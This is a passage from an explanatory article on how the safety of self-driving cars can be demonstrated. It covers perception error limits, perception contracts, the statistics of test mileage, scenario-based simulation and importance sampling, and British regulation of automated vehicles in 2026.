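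Koopman and colleagues objected that the rules were too cautious. They wrote that the model would imply a speed of 10–15 mph when a child is playing near parked cars, while people "can and do drive safely at 20-25mph". Blake was one of the paper's contributors, so this isn't necessarily his own view.

The objection is only partly fair. Suppose the child runs out 10 metres ahead of a car that takes half a second to respond and then brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. At 15 mph the car stops in under 7 metres, but at 25 mph it hits the child at about 18 mph. Drivers who pass at 25 mph take the risk that a child will run out, and nearly always none does. Mobileye's model allows a similar risk, because it can use an assumed limit on a hidden pedestrian's speed, and a lower limit permits the car to go faster. FPR would give the hidden child no weight, since perception has not detected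 her.

Mobileye's proofs about driving all assume that the positions of other road users are known. For perception, the company set a separate target of one dangerous error in a billion hours. It proposed combining three detection systems, based on different technologies, by majority vote. If each system misses a danger with probability *p* and reports a false one with probability *p*, the vote is wrong with probability at most 6*cp*², where *c* measures how far the systems' errors coincide. If the errors are independent, *c* is 1, and the vote meets the target even if each system fails about once in 77,000 hours. Testing each system separately then takes on the order of 100,000 hours instead of a billion.

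That saving depends on *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that fog makes a camera miss objects but makes lidar report false ones, so their errors should rarely coincide. This is reasonable for fog, but not for every shared cause of failure. If 5% of each system's errors coincide with another's, the limit rises to about 4 in a million hours, nearly 4,000 times the target. Testing for 100,000 hours would probably not reveal the problem, because the expected number of coinciding misses for any pair of systems would be about 0.06.

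### Guarantees that hold within stated error limits

Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, includes the assumption about perception in the guarantee itself, as what he and his colleagues call a perception contract. The contract lists the readings that perception may give for every actual situation. Perception must stay within that list in all the specified conditions (conformance), and the controller must keep the vehicle safe whichever of the listed readings it receives (correctness).

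Say a car has 60 centimetres to spare on each side of its lane, and the controller keeps the measured offset from the centre below 30. If the measurement is never wrong by more than 25 centimetres, the true offset stays below 55 and the car stays in its lane. This can be proved without understanding the neural network, but the proof no longer holds if fog increases the error to 40 centimetres. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* reports that Mitra's team has used this method to prove the safety of lane tracking for cars and of landing systems for aircraft.

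In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used the idea in reverse, to correct perception while the car is moving. Their software works out which true situations could have produced a given reading and makes the controller act on the riskiest. If the camera reading is that the car in front is 30 metres away, and the true distance could be anything from 22 to 35 metres, the controller brakes as if it were 22.

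The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, on 54 combinations of road, weather and controller. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With ordinary learned perception, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The other 45, in rain and fog that the researchers had deliberately made extreme, ended in a collision or outside the lane. The correction made 33 of those 45 runs safe and lengthened the journeys by an average of only 2.8%. In the remaining 12, perception had broken the contract. Nine of those 12 used the same steering method, which had been safe with perfect perception, so some controllers seem to tolerate a breach better than others.

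The weak point is conformance, which the team could only estimate from data. On test data the software had not trained on, the true situation was among the predicted ones 91.2% of the time, so about one reading in eleven broke the contract. The guarantee doesn't cover these breaches, though many of them do no harm.

Missed detections are also hard to handle in this scheme. A contract can limit the size of an error in distance, but to allow for a miss, it would have to permit the reading "nothing ahead" when a car is stopped 20 metres in front. The controller would then have to allow for a stopped car whenever it received that reading, so it would have to drive very slowly even on empty roads.

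## What evidence should come before release

FPR and perception contracts both need test data on how often and how badly perception fails. FiveAI's 2019 certification paper is the company's fullest account of the testing it wanted before driverless cars went into service in Britain. Four of the paper's contributors, including Blake, advised FiveAI, but the paper doesn't show who wrote which part.

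### Why road miles are not enough

The obvious way to prove that a car is safe is to drive it a long way and count the crashes. If its true rate of fatal crashes is *r* per mile, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is about e⁻ʳⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *r*, testers need enough clean miles to bring this probability down to 5%:

*n* = ln(20) / *r* ≈ 3 / *r*

For one fatal crash per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, this comes to 300 million miles without a fatal crash.

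Kalra and Paddock (2016) did the same calculation in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US think tank RAND, using a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They got 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph about 12.5 years. Their figure is below 300 million only because they used a slightly higher death rate. Smith (2018) quoted it to fellow safety engineers in *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*.

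Even 300 million miles is optimistic, because a car that only just met the target would have a 95% chance of a fatal crash over that distance, and a car twice as safe would still have a 78% chance. After one fatal crash, the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles.

Koopman and colleagues put the requirement at billions of varied miles for each build of the hardware and software, though they showed no calculation. They wanted testing to start again with each build because fixing one fault can introduce others. RAND's hundred cars cover about 22 million miles a year, so a company that updated its software every fortnight would get only 840,000 miles on each version. A full restart seems excessive for an update that only changes a dashboard icon, but retraining a neural network can alter its response to scenes the engineers never meant to affect, and it is then hard to say how much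 the earlier miles count as evidence.

Road testing works much better for common events. Showing that a car meets the certification paper's target of one collision per 200,000 miles takes only 600,000 miles without a collision. Deaths and serious injuries are harder to test for because they are rarer. Waymo's driverless cars have now driven almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but they did so after release and with many versions of the software.

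### The certification paper's alternative

Koopman and colleagues kept road driving but changed its purpose to discovering what the specification has left out. Testers look for strange hazards, vandalised signs, misleading map data and people who break the rules, including people who behave differently because the car is driverless. Each discovery leads to a new requirement, a new test or a more realistic simulator, and the search never ends because the roads keep changing.

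Engineers then write the discoveries down as scenarios. Pegasus, a German government-funded project that the paper takes as a model, describes each scenario at three levels. The first is plain text, such as "a cyclist pulls out from behind a parked van". The second gives ranges, perhaps 5 to 15 mph for the cyclist's speed and 10 to 40 metres for the distance. The third gives exact values that a simulator can run.

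Testing in simulation also requires a definition of good driving, so the contributors wanted a Digital Highway Code, a version of traffic law and driving conventions that software can check. It would have to cover exceptions, such as when a car may cross the centre line to get round an obstruction. Some rules are hard to put in this form. Hawasly, Sadeghi and colleagues (2022), in *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack*, a paper from Five, point to the Highway Code's rule that overtaking drivers should move back to the left as soon as they can but not "cut in". Human drivers understand roughly what that means, but for software it has to be specified as a distance in metres, which changes with speed.

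The simulator replays each scenario with small variations, a technique called fuzzing. Combining ten speeds, ten distances, five kinds of light and four kinds of weather turns the cyclist scenario into 2,000 tests. Other simulations use scenarios that nobody has met on the road, or copy a whole district as a "digital twin".

The same test can give different results when repeated, because of random noise or tiny differences in timing. The contributors therefore wanted enough repeats to reach a stated confidence level. They gave no number, but by the road-miles formula, about 3,000 runs without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

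Finally, someone other than the developer has to check the evidence. Early in the paper, the certification authority repeats a random sample of the developer's tests and audits its quality control. Later in the paper, independent test houses run the full catalogue of scenarios for the roads and conditions in question. Running the full catalogue costs more, but a developer can't pass just because a random sample missed the system's failures.

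### Searching for failures and counting them

Testers can use a simulator to search for failures or to estimate how often they happen. Searching means concentrating the tests on low sun, worn markings and other conditions that nearly caused a crash in earlier tests, whereas estimating requires sampling situations as often as they occur in real traffic.

A directed search deliberately picks dangerous situations, so 40 crashes in 1,000 runs does not mean that the car crashes in 4% of all situations. But 1,000 ordinary runs without a crash are compatible with a failure rate of one in 400, which would be far too high. Koopman and colleagues favoured directed search for finding defects and accepted that it gives a poor estimate of the overall failure rate. A regulator that wants to compare the car with human drivers needs that rate as well.

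### Perception error models

Both jobs require a huge number of runs, and perception is the slow part. To test the whole system, the simulator has to generate realistic camera or lidar data for every frame, and the detector has to process it. A perception error model is a small statistical model that replaces both steps. It takes the true positions of objects and predicts what the real detector would output, including when it would miss an object.

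Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021), in *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, trained such a model on a lidar detector's output. All seven authors worked at Five, and they thanked Blake for discussions about perception error models. Their model uses each object's position, motion, size and how much of it is hidden to give a probability of detection and a distribution for the position error. Each simulated frame took 0.087 seconds instead of 1.64.

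In one test, a car ahead swerved out of the lane and revealed a parked one. The test car had to brake at full force with the real detector, and at the same moment and force with the error model. With perfect perception, it needed only 9% of full braking. When the simulated errors were random position errors with no missed detections, the car followed almost the same path as with perfect perception. FPR covers only position errors, so it would have left out the missed detections that mattered in this scenario.

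A larger test used a second detector and varied town and motorway driving:

| | Real detector | Error model | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 seconds | 63 seconds | 471 seconds |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

The collision counts match well, but the timing matches less closely. The gap in completed routes arose because the real detector sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle, which disrupted the planner, while the error model cannot produce false alarms. The 23 collisions with perfect perception also suggest that the planner was not very good. Since the lidar data in these tests came from a simulator, the results don't show that the model reproduces failures on real roads.

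### Estimating rare crashes

Even with fast simulation, rare crashes are expensive to count. Say each run ends in a crash with probability *p*. In *N* runs we expect *Np* crashes, and for a rare event this count typically varies by about √(*Np*). The relative standard error, meaning the typical error as a share of the true value, is therefore

√(*Np*) / *Np* = 1 / √(*Np*)

A standard error of 1% requires *Np* = 10,000. If *p* is one in 10,000, *N* is 100 million.

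Ramamoorthy's lecture slides give a trillion for the same case, with no derivation. That is 10,000 times too many by the formula in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022). He may have assumed that the result of a single run varies by about 1, which would give a trillion, but for an event this rare it varies by about 0.01.

A hundred million runs of 100 frames each, at 0.087 seconds a frame, would take one computer 28 years or a thousand computers ten days. A large company could afford that, and a million runs would give a standard error of 10%, which is enough for most decisions. Plain sampling becomes impractical when crashes are much rarer than assumed here.

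Importance sampling avoids the problem by making failures more common in simulation and then correcting for the change. Suppose a crash requires five missed detections in a row, each with a probability of 1%. It would happen once in 10 billion runs. If the simulator raises the probability of each miss to 50%, one run in 32 ends in a crash. Each crash is then given a weight of (0.01/0.5)⁵, or 3.2 in a billion, and multiplying that by 1/32 gives the original probability of one in 10 billion. A thousand runs are enough to estimate it with a relative standard error of about 18%.

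Innes and Ramamoorthy tried this on a simulated car following another that suddenly brakes. They built their error model from a camera detector's results on KITTI, the collection of real traffic scenes that Blake and his co-authors had used to test FPR. Ten thousand plain runs produced no crashes. Setting the chance of every detection to 50% produced many, but most included harmless misses that made the whole run extremely improbable, and the resulting estimate of the crash probability was around 10⁻⁴⁸. Their own method learned to cause misses only when the cars were close. It estimated the probability at 5 in 10¹⁵ after about a thousand training runs and a final hundred, 52 of which ended in a crash.

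The figure of 5 in 10¹⁵ is not credible for a real car. The error model accounts for the type, position and angle of the vehicle ahead and how much of it is hidden, but not for weather, time of day or reflections, which is an acknowledged limitation. Given one detected vehicle and one missed vehicle, the model rated the detected one as easier to detect 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

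The model also samples each frame separately, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely only if the listed conditions explain both. In Innes and Ramamoorthy's example, a detector is 99% accurate, takes 20 images a second and causes a crash if it misses an obstacle for a full second. They calculate the probability as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if one miss in a thousand has a cause that lasts the whole second, such as glare, the probability is at least one in 100,000. Importance sampling can estimate the model's crash rate very efficiently, but the answer can still be wrong by 35 orders of magnitude. To check for this, engineers would have to compare how long the model's misses last with how long misses last in carefully labelled recordings from real roads.

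### Disengagements and disclosure

Outsiders can't make that comparison unless companies release their data. At the Macau forum in 2025, Blake called on companies to be more open about how they measure safety and report their findings. According to Macao News, he said that the industry's disclosures were inconsistent and often not public, so regulators lacked information when writing rules.

Companies have published disengagement rates, which measure how often control passes from the automated system to the human safety driver during testing. Blake showed the range of rates for different vehicles and pointed out that companies have a lot of discretion over when to disengage. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that lets the car continue, even if the software is identical and the first company is testing more safely.

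The average distance between disengagements also depends on which roads the car drives. A car that disengages every 100 miles in town and every 10,000 miles on motorways would average one disengagement per 198 miles if it drove half its miles on each. With no improvement to the car, driving 95% of its miles on motorways would raise the average to one per 1,680 miles.

In 2019, Koopman and colleagues had already criticized California's reporting of miles per disengagement. They called such measures statistically meaningless and potentially harmful, because a company that wants a good figure has a reason to discourage its safety drivers from intervening.

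Companies have a serious argument against full disclosure. Discovering rare scenarios is very expensive, and the certification paper compares it to drug development, where patents protect the investment. The paper proposed that developers submit their scenarios confidentially to a certification authority, and that independent test houses run them on every company's software. A company that failed would learn only something like "failed in interaction with a cyclist", so it would have to improve its handling of cyclists in general rather than patch its software to pass one test.

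The contributors saw an advantage in the test houses being outside freedom of information law, so nobody could force them to reveal a company's detailed results. This conflicts somewhat with what Blake asked for six years later. But the trade-secret argument is mainly a reason to keep the scenarios secret. It is a much weaker reason to hide crash counts, mileage by type of road or the definition of a disengagement, and Blake's call was mainly about how companies measure safety.

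### The StreetWise safety case

FiveAI had to make a safety case of its own for the StreetWise trial in 2019. TRL, a transport research company, published an abridged version that October. The route ran seven miles between Croydon and Bromley, with speed limits of up to 30 mph. FiveAI tested software changes in simulation, then on a test track, and then on public roads, at first without passengers. TRL and the insurer Direct Line had to approve each stage. TRL called itself an independent assessor, though it also belonged to the project's consortium.

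The public version gives no error rates for perception. Its argument hardly depends on them, because it describes the safety driver as "the primary mitigation" for the risks of automated driving. A test engineer in the passenger seat watched the system and told the driver when to take over.

Testing with a safety driver is sensible, but it provides evidence about a car with an alert professional at the wheel. Suppose, for illustration, that the driver must intervene every 100 miles to prevent a collision and fails one time in a thousand. There would then be a collision every 100,000 miles with the driver, and every 100 miles without. FiveAI recorded disengagements in the trial but used them to improve the system, which is a better use than ranking companies.

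### British rules in 2026

London's first commercial service has the same arrangement. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026, and a photograph with the Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) shows a driver with his hands ready to intervene. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the law requires a driver because Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A permit scheme that allows trials without a safety driver opened on 15 May, but by early September no operator in London had completed even the scheme's first stage.

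That scheme is an early part of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which Jones Day, in *Driverless Vehicles on British Roads* (2026), expects to come fully into force from late 2027. Safety is only one consideration for local approval. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) also lists congestion, accessibility and the emergency services among its criteria for consent.

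Under the Act, authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use must improve road safety in Britain. The draft statement of safety principles in the UK government's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets the standard at equivalence, the lowest level the Act allows. This is still stricter than matching the average driver. Any comparison would have to use unimpaired, attentive British drivers, so Waymo's American figures would not be enough. The consultation on the draft closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

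The certification paper proposed a numerical target of half the human collision rate. The government decided against a numerical target, partly because pilots would be too small to give statistically significant results in the short to medium term. This is right for serious injuries. Britain has one reported serious injury per 12.6 million miles, so testers would need about 38 million miles without one, which would take 50 cars driving 100 miles a day each over 20 years. But the same cars would cover the 600,000 miles needed for the paper's collision target in four months. A numerical target for minor collisions is therefore feasible, provided someone can establish a reliable human benchmark.

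The draft sets out ten principles about behaviour, such as detecting hazards and adapting to the weather, instead of a number. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess pilot schemes. A driving test works for people because someone who notices one pedestrian will almost certainly notice the next, whatever that pedestrian is carrying, but an examiner can't assume this of a learned perception system.

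In other respects the British plans resemble the 2019 proposals. Evidence can come from simulation, test tracks and roads. A United Nations regulation would require a structured safety case and a review of the test methods; the government expected it in early 2027 if countries adopted it. The draft principles include no machine-readable highway code or shared catalogue of scenarios, but the government has yet to consult on the details of authorisation. It must also publish a yearly report on the performance of self-driving vehicles, and it has powers to demand data from companies. This would go some way towards what Blake wanted, depending on which measures the government chooses.

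The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes a newer method, developed by Warwick researchers with Wayve, for assessing the data used to train and test a self-driving car. Siddartha Khastgir, one of the certification paper's contributors, presented it to a UN working party. Assessors first check whether the data covers everything the car may meet, including conditions outside its operational design domain. A car that isn't designed for snow but will drive in London needs some snow in its data, because it occasionally snows there. Next they check whether conditions appear in the data about as often as in reality. The developer can then argue that the car is safe despite any remaining gaps.

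The university overstates what the framework can do when it says the framework will determine whether a system is safe enough for the road. A detector can miss people in snow even if the dataset contains exactly the right amount of snow. A dataset with realistic proportions also contains very few examples of rare cases. If one pedestrian in a thousand carries a large sheet of plywood, a representative set of 10,000 pedestrians contains about ten who do. A detector that misses 20% of such people has an 11% chance of detecting all ten. Koopman and colleagues wanted to weight test scenarios by potential harm as well as frequency, which would put many more of these people in the test.
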